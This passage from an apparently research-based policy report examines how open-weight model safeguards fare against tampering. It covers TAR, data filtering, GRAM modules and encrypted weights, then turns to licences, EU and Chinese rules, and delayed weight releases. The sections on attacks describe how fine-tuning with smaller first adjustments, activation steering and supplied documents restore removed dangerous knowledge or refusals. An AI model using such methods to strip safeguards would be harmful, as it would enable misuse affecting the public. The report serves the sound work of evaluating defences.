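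A safety test of the base model doesn't cover any of these versions. Toh and Jain describe how a model that passed its evaluation can lead to derivatives that would have failed, with no arrangement for anyone to test them before use. Other people then build on the derivatives, and each round takes the models further from the one the developer evaluated. This also makes it harder to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong, as Casper and colleagues point out, and easier for someone along the way to add hidden harmful behaviour.

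### The cost of the largest models

A model's size gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues accept that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. An ordinary user wouldn't have the hardware to run Kimi K3, whether the original or a modified version.

But a group with enough money could host a derivative without safeguards and sell access to people who can't run it themselves, as companies already do with ordinary open-weight models. Smaller models are also improving. The version of gpt-oss that beat experts at answering questions about biological threats began as a model that fits on one chip.

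## Weights designed to run but resist change

Ordinary users can download a version of a model without safeguards only if somebody has removed them, so a developer could try to publish weights whose safeguards are very hard to remove. Researchers have trained models to resist further training, kept dangerous material out of the training data, and cut out part of a model before release. They have also tried encrypting the weights or sealing them inside special hardware.

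### All change or only harmful change

Weights that resisted all fine-tuning would give people runnable access without modifiable access, much as a compiled program does. They would also prevent most research that depends on weights, since most such research in Miller and colleagues' sample involved changing a model. Weights that resisted only harmful fine-tuning would be more useful, because a hospital could still adapt the model to read X-rays, while someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would find it hard to train the model to provide it.

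*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes PMP, a method intended to block all fine-tuning. During the original training, the developer concentrates the learning in a subset of the weights. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps the list of selected ones, called a mask, secret. The published model runs normally, but fine-tuning it without the mask changes the weights in ways the original training did not prepare them for, which destabilises the model. In tests on language models, unauthorised fine-tuning gave consistently worse results across several architectures, tasks and settings.

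PMP would suit a staged release well. A developer could publish the weights first and the mask later, or give the mask only to approved customers. But the protection lasts only as long as the mask stays secret, and in the meantime honest users can't adapt the model either.

*SOPHON* (2024) blocks fine-tuning only for tasks that the developer chooses. Its tests covered seven restricted tasks, six model architectures, three fine-tuning methods and five optimizers. Fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task took about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, or more. That would be an enormous barrier for a leading language model, but SOPHON's models were small image classifiers and image generators, according to Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, who set out to protect language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

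### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to produce scrambled internal signals whenever it was given dangerous text. This hides the dangerous knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning soon brings it back, so a second stage of training prepares the model for fine-tuning attacks.

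The second stage has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. The program repeats this 750 times with a variety of attacks. Each time, it tries to reduce

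λ₁ × L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ),

where θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. L₁ is low when the attacked copy is bad at dangerous text, and L₂ is low when the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The two λs set the balance between these aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When the program tried to maximize the attacked copy's errors, the attack went badly for its first few steps and then recovered. Maximizing the copy's uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually disrupted the attack from start to finish.

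Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model by attacking it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions avoid truly hazardous details but cover knowledge that an expert in weapons from these fields would have. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with the original model and with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge.

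| Field | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, original model and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

The attacks restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had removed but very little of what TAR had removed. TAR reduced the model's general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points and was less reliable against adapters. A version of TAR that protected refusals did only slightly better than ordinary refusal training, with jailbreak prompts working 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training.

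### Why such results are easy to overstate

A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) from Princeton and Google retested the published TAR model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the tests could break the defence. They first repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and varying only the random choices in training. The results varied widely. The published figures fell within the range, but the best run of every attack scored above 60% on biology, close to the model's score before TAR. The best run matters because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

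Qi and colleagues also made the attacks more dependable by switching to a widely used training program and making the first adjustments smaller. A model protected by TAR produces huge gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which make the first few adjustments large enough to ruin it. Smaller first adjustments avoid this damage, so the model can relearn the dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on harmless biology brought back much of the dangerous knowledge.

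The first published version of TAR had retained some of the knowledge. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in their standard format, but above 45% when the same questions were formatted as an ordinary chat. TAR's developers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense.

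Both versions also lost abilities that the original tests hadn't measured.

| Test | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The result in the last row is a particular problem for a safeguard, because training the model to resist attacks on one kind of knowledge seems to have damaged its ordinary refusals.

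Qi and colleagues found similar problems with a second defence, RepNoise, and think other defences could have them too. They conclude that developers should state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, not that such work is useless. Safe manufacturers already do this. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

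Defences still do worse in other people's tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when somebody else attacks them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* should make results easier to compare because it tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

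Researchers are still proposing new defences of this kind. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) starts from the observation that a model may know little about a forbidden subject and still learn it quickly. Its method looks for the parts of the model that would enable this learning and weakens them before release, while training on other material to preserve ordinary abilities. This target is sensible, but the history of TAR is a good reason not to rely on the method until other researchers have tried to break it.

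### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning can restore hidden knowledge quickly because much of it is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

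The full filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass through. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates whether each remaining document is really about the dangerous subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version of the filter omits the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which removed between 8% and 10% of the training documents.

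The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but poorly on questions about biological threats. They scored no better than chance on a version of the WMDP questions that doesn't show the possible answers together. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, some with adapters and some in full. The filtered models still did far worse than the unfiltered model on biological threats, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

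O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the models' knowledge of biological threats didn't increase. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. A company can therefore adapt a filtered model for its own purposes without accidentally removing the protection. Of the defences tested so far, filtering comes closest to resisting only harmful changes.

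Filtering has a serious weakness, which is that someone can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A model that can search the web could find such papers for itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts in this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the danger is limited because someone who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can interpret the papers better than its user can. As Casper and colleagues point out, nobody has properly compared how useful filtered and unfiltered models are when both can search.

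Ten thousand steps of training isn't much in absolute terms either. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and its 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the model's original training data. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to collect it. Once someone shared such a dataset, though, others could use it without paying to build it again.

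Filtering seems to be effective for large bodies of technical knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as being rude or willing to help with crimes, which a model can pick up without any particular set of facts. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on versions of the biology documents rewritten to contain false information, but this was no better than leaving the documents out. Their models were small and not very capable, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter may matter. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap heavily, as in cybersecurity.

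### Moonshot AI's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming. The company announced the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026. It said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

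According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest may have remained because finding flaws in a program takes much the same skill as writing and correcting one.

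Moonshot may also have started too late. In the newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Andreas Maier (2026) infers from the models' similar size that K3.1 Pro and K3 share a base and differ mainly in later training. If so, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data before training began.

Outside tests confirm that K3.1 Pro is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares how well the two models break into three simulated company networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on this test. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot can still say it met its stated aim, because more capable closed models exist. But that aim only keeps open weights from surpassing the best closed models, so the hacking ability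 that anyone can download will rise as closed models improve.

### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering training data removes a capability for everyone, including vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks. A developer could train one model with the dangerous material and another without it, but training separate models for several sensitive fields would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a single model with removable parts.

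The GRAM method adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive field. Every training document carries a label. If a document is about virology, the training program turns on the virology module alongside the main part of the model, called the core. It always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology collects mostly in the module. On ordinary documents, the program trains the core and occasionally turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete any module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge in that field.

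Roland and colleagues measure what is left by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text in a field as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. They first tried the method on children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as sensitive. With the module for stories about aliens in place, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. On stories about deadlines, whose module was missing, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data. Neither deadline score is close to zero because a model that can write other stories already knows a lot about writing one with a deadline.

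In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be included or left out, which gives 16 possible versions of the model. GRAM did about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training needed for five separate models. GRAM also worked better than filtering when some data was unlabelled. When half the documents had no labels, it scored 0.60 on the capabilities it was meant to remove, while filtering scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar documents without labels.

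Ordinary adapters worked nearly as well when every document had a label. Roland and colleagues trained a core on filtered data, then trained a separate adapter for each sensitive field. The developer could withhold an adapter just as it could a module. The main disadvantage was that the adapters interfered with one another when several were used together.

Withholding a module limits a release by subject, rather than by whether people can run or change the model. People who download the core can run, fine-tune and study it as freely as any other open-weight model, and the developer can offer the complete version to approved users through a hosted service. The developer could also publish a module later, after more testing. But if a module leaked, anyone with the core could add it back.

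GRAM has been tested less thoroughly against tampering than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing capabilities with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this much better than a method that removed knowledge after training. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also accept that some harmful and useful capabilities overlap too much for any method to separate them.

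*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses later training using a mixture-of-experts model, a design like Kimi K3's in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts called experts. The method concentrates hazardous knowledge in certain experts and keeps those experts in place while the model learns to follow instructions. The router continues to send hazardous material to them, so the model stores what it learns from that material mainly in those experts. The developer then removes them from the public release and keeps the full model for authorised users.

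### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

Even if nobody could fine-tune a model's weights, there would still be other ways to change its behaviour. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own hardware may not need to change the weights, because they can alter the numbers passing between its layers while it runs. This often takes much less compute than training and, by this report's definitions, needs only runnable access. The provider of a hosted model can prevent it by denying users access to those numbers.

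O'Brien and colleagues included attacks of this kind in their tests. The filtered models withstood them on the harder question format but not on ordinary multiple choice. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for picking the right option rather than revealing hidden knowledge of biology. Such an attack can bring out more when a model has the knowledge and only refuses to share it.

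### Encrypted weights and sealed hardware

The remaining methods try to let people use weights they can't read. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) replaces part of a model with a Taylor series, a sum of simpler terms that approximates a function. The user gets numbers that produce nearly the same answers as the original weights, but doesn't get the weights themselves. A protected Mistral model averaged 46.0% on four tests, compared with 46.1% for the original. A fine-tuned version averaged 7.8% and scored 12% on a four-choice exam where guessing would give 25%.

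The protected model also generates text more slowly, and the developer can slow it further by using more terms. *Taylor Unswift* presents this as an advantage because it discourages large-scale unauthorised use, but honest users face the same delay. People can still distil the model into one they can change.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish encrypted weights but keep the only means of encrypting prompts for them. Users would then have to send every prompt to the developer first, who could refuse a request or shut off access. But Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as a 70-billion-parameter model has.

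A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. The user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a model, and researchers don't yet know how much a developer would have to withhold to make this too expensive.

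Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so that it runs only on them. Casper and colleagues think this is useful at best in niche applications, because the chips are specialised and the arrangement would be hard to maintain as models and hardware change. They don't count any of these three methods as open-weight release, since users can't run the complete model independently. They discuss the methods as possible steps towards open-weight release, during which the developer could watch for problems.

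Locked hardware makes more sense for closed models that a customer wants on its own premises. In 2025, for example, Google began offering Gemini for customers' own data centres, mainly for organisations that can't send their data to an outside cloud. These customers keep their data in-house but don't receive weights they can freely change. If the machines are also cut off from the internet, the provider can't watch for misuse, so the provider relies more on the hardware. A single person who extracted the weights could publish them as an ordinary file, which the hardware would no longer protect.

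Apple separates use from adaptation with permissions. In 2025 it let other companies' apps use the language model built into its newer phones and computers. Developers could also train and test adapters for the model with Apple's toolkit, but they needed further permission from Apple to include an adapter in a published app. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new adapter when Apple updated the model. Apple can enforce the permission requirement because it controls the software on its devices and the store that distributes the apps.

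## Licences and laws that treat running and changing differently

A developer who posts weights on a public site doesn't control the devices and apps that use them, as Apple does with its own models, so only a licence or a law can forbid changing the model.

### Open-source licences and the form people can modify

Copyright lets a program's author decide who may copy or adapt it, and a licence gives others some of those rights. Licences for commercial software usually let customers run the program but not alter or reverse-engineer it, both of which are already hard to do with compiled code.

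An open-source licence has to allow people to both run and change the software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its page *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* repeats the rule from that definition that a program must come with its source code, so a compiled program alone doesn't qualify. The code must be in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it.

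In 2024 the organisation published a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. They must also have the "preferred form" for making modifications, which has three parts:

- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete code for training and running the system
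- the parameters, including the weights

Developers don't have to publish data they can't share, but they must describe it. The Open Source Initiative argues that training data isn't equivalent to source code.

This is more than fine-tuning requires, and most open-weight models fail the definition even if their licences allow every kind of change.

The Open Source Initiative's definition leaves open whether model parameters are "free by their nature" or need a licence, and the Initiative expects the law to become clearer. Courts might decide that copyright doesn't cover numbers that a training program produced. A ban on modifying weights would then have to rest mainly on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it generally wouldn't bind someone who got the file from a leak.

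### Licences that restrict the purpose

A developer could still publish weights under a licence that allowed running them but forbade changing them. Creative Commons licences are common for texts and images, and the no-derivatives ones come close to this. Version 4.0 of these lets people adapt a work privately but not share the result.

The main licences for open-weight models instead allow changes and, if they restrict anything, restrict who may use the model and for what.

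| Licence | Example | Running | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | For any purpose | Yes, keeping the licence and notices |
| RAIL (Responsible AI Licence) | BLOOM | Not for listed harmful purposes | Yes, but the restrictions generally pass to derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 8B | Within Meta's acceptable-use policy | Yes, with rules on naming and attribution |
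| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 2 9B | Within Google's prohibited-use policy | Yes, but notices and restrictions pass to derivatives |
| Qwen Research License | Qwen2.5 3B | Non-commercial only | Non-commercial only |

Most of these details come from the licence notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) and from *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which sorts model licences into families. The MIT licence, which the Chinese company Z.ai used for GLM-4.5, is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Terms can differ within a model family. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, use Apache 2.0.

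Llama's licence also has terms aimed at competitors. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), a company needs separate permission from Meta if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Llama 3's licence legally limits distillation by forbidding the use of the model's outputs to improve models outside the Llama family.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found customised licences with use restrictions on 17.8% of the models it examined. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. The paper explains that developers can't simply attach such a policy to a standard open-source licence, because those licences allow use for any purpose. Some, such as the GPL, also forbid adding restrictions to derivatives.

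### How far the terms reach into derivatives

A restriction such as a ban on surveillance is of little use if it covers only the original model. So under RAIL and similar licences, everyone who publishes a derivative is expected to repeat the restrictions, which otherwise don't appear in the new model's files.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 direct links between a model and one derived from it, such as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merger of several models or a compressed copy. They then found 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful use and traced 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away.

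The share of descendants that still showed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would show them after three steps. The decline was broadly similar in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether public records were enough to determine which terms applied to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if it had no recognisable licence, if an ancestor had none, or if it combined models with conflicting terms that couldn't be reconciled from the records. Only 38% of models were decidable one step from the original. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

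Licence terms also weaken in ordinary software, but less completely. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages that depend on software under the GPL, which requires derivatives to keep the same licence. They scored each package's licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step along the dependency chain and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. A Python package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, so anyone can look up their licences. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, and its author has to state where they came from. The comparison is loose because the GPL is about sharing source code rather than preventing harm.

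Xu and colleagues simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. Requiring models to inherit their ancestors' terms did not help until well over half of the unlicensed models complied, partly because many had no ancestor with a recognisable licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. The share of models that are decidable currently falls below 20% by the seventh step. If three-quarters of the unlicensed models declared a licence, the share would not fall below 20% until about the twentieth step on average, though the simulations varied widely.

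More terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a project used a model, it dropped restrictive terms by adopting a permissive licence in 35.5% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) looked only at licences written for machine learning and found that applications kept the model's licence in 4.2% of cases.

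These studies measure what people disclose. As Xu and colleagues stress, an obligation can remain legally binding after everyone has stopped mentioning it. But a company that downloads a fifth-generation derivative may have no practical way to learn of the obligation, and the original developer may not know the derivative exists.

A ban on publishing derivatives might be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful uses, because Hugging Face could remove an unauthorised derivative without finding out what anyone did with it. It would still have to recognise the model as a derivative, and an uploader could leave the original's name off the page to evade the ban.

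### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from these three duties, but only if people are allowed to change the models.

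The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the conditions for the open-source exemption. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and can't charge for access. Every provider, open-source or not, still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

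EU law gives developers a small incentive to let people change a model as well as run it. A company that publishes a model people may only run has more paperwork than one that publishes a similar model people may also change. The reasoning, which has little to do with misuse, is that open models already provide transparency and help research.

The incentive does not apply to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Even under an open licence, providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

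The Commission defines open source differently from the Open Source Initiative. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, so some RAIL-style terms might qualify. It also lets developers verify users' identities for security, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly. But it rules out research-only licences and limits based on the number of users, which appears to exclude Llama's licence.

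### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Anyone who modifies a model could in principle take on a provider's duties for the new version. The Commission applies those duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

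Suppose a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A hospital downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100,000 radiology reports of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That makes 300 million tokens. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the hospital has used

300 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.002%

of the original computation. To reach a third, it would need 5 trillion tokens, almost 17,000 times as many.

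If the hospital can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the hospital's fine-tuning would take

6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about 260 times less than the threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a hundred times higher.

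O'Brien and colleagues used almost the same amount of text when they tried to teach filtered models about biological threats. An attacker who did this to the 70-billion-parameter model would also be far below a third. The indicator measures how much training someone did, which is a poor guide to whether the result is dangerous. The Commission could still argue that a small but dangerous change was significant, because the fraction is only an indicator and the guidelines aren't binding. But the indicator is mainly meant to spare people who make ordinary modifications, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it.

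The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have changed the fraction.

A modifier who passes the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that responsibility stays with the original provider when a modification falls below the threshold. An exception may apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name.

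Hosted fine-tuning can also make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission says that control of the weights may help to decide this, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. A provider that keeps the weights and trains them on a customer's data might therefore itself count as the modifier.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. The proposed controls depend on where a model runs and who holds it, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

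| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use a model through an API, website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad | Covered, with simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres there |
| Exports restricted technology as open source | Covered, with simpler licensing |
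| Exports technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would completely ban exports of the core technologies of both large models trained on the country's key sensitive data and AI agents that serve national defence or core government affairs.

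The draft comes closer than the EU rules to separating running from changing, because the options it leaves unrestricted for new models keep the weights with the Chinese company. But as reported, it doesn't mention modification. Fine-tuning through an API would apparently fall outside the controls, while installing a model abroad only to run it could need a licence.

The government can intervene only once with open weights, before they are published. If the developer gets permission and releases the model, the technology becomes public, and the controls no longer cover it or anything people build from it. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Allowing open release under a simplified licence would do little to prevent misuse unless officials refused permission for dangerous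 models.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world.

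The United States took a much lighter approach in 2025. In July, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on safety standards and reporting, which left voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency.

### Rules without a technical barrier

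Legal rules work best against organisations that regulators or licensors can identify and that have something to lose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A cloud company that sold access to a model in breach of its licence would also risk a lawsuit, and its customers could see what it was selling. A ban on modification might restrain such a company almost as well as a technical barrier.

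Rights holders can enforce a licence more easily if they know who has the model. *Don't Trust the Label* advises anyone who needs others to comply to add contracts or gated access, because labels alone are unreliable. For example, a developer that gives weights to ten named universities can ban modification in each contract and knows whom to question if an altered copy appears.

Such terms are much harder to enforce against a government or an anonymous individual. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes. Someone who removes a model's refusals in private may already be planning a crime more serious than breaking a licence. If that person publishes the modified model anonymously, the Commission can order the original provider to recall its model from the market, but the order won't affect existing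 copies.

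## Delayed weights: releases that allowed use first and change later

Licences and laws have little effect on copies of a model's weights that people already have, but the developer decides when to release the first copy. Until then, the developer can host the model, which lets people run it but not change it unless the developer also offers fine-tuning. In 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all published the weights of large models ten days to two weeks after releasing the hosted versions.

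### GPT-2 and staging by size

The best-known staged release in AI, OpenAI's GPT-2, was staged by model size rather than by allowing use first and change later. When OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019, its text was unusually fluent for the time. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, straight away, but held back the largest because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

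OpenAI published weights at every step, so anyone who could run a version could also fine-tune it. The steps limited only how capable a model people had. They gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a model the same size as the one OpenAI had been holding back.

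### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

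According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. The card describes the model's hacking ability as emergent and says it "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the company apparently didn't expect the model to improve so much at turning those flaws into exploits (working attacks).

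| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's figures, and the comparisons between companies are rough. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for how fast each model produces text, so it doesn't measure clock time. Z.ai also doesn't list the Anthropic model among those it ran on ExploitGym, so that score probably came from elsewhere.

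Z.ai first let selected security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Customers could then use it through Z.ai's API or a coding subscription costing $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. While the full model's weights were still unavailable, the company published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters compared with the full model's 753 billion. As with GPT-2, people could change the smaller model before the larger one.

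KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the full weights to 28 August, while noze gives 25 August. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days.

### What Z.ai tested and changed

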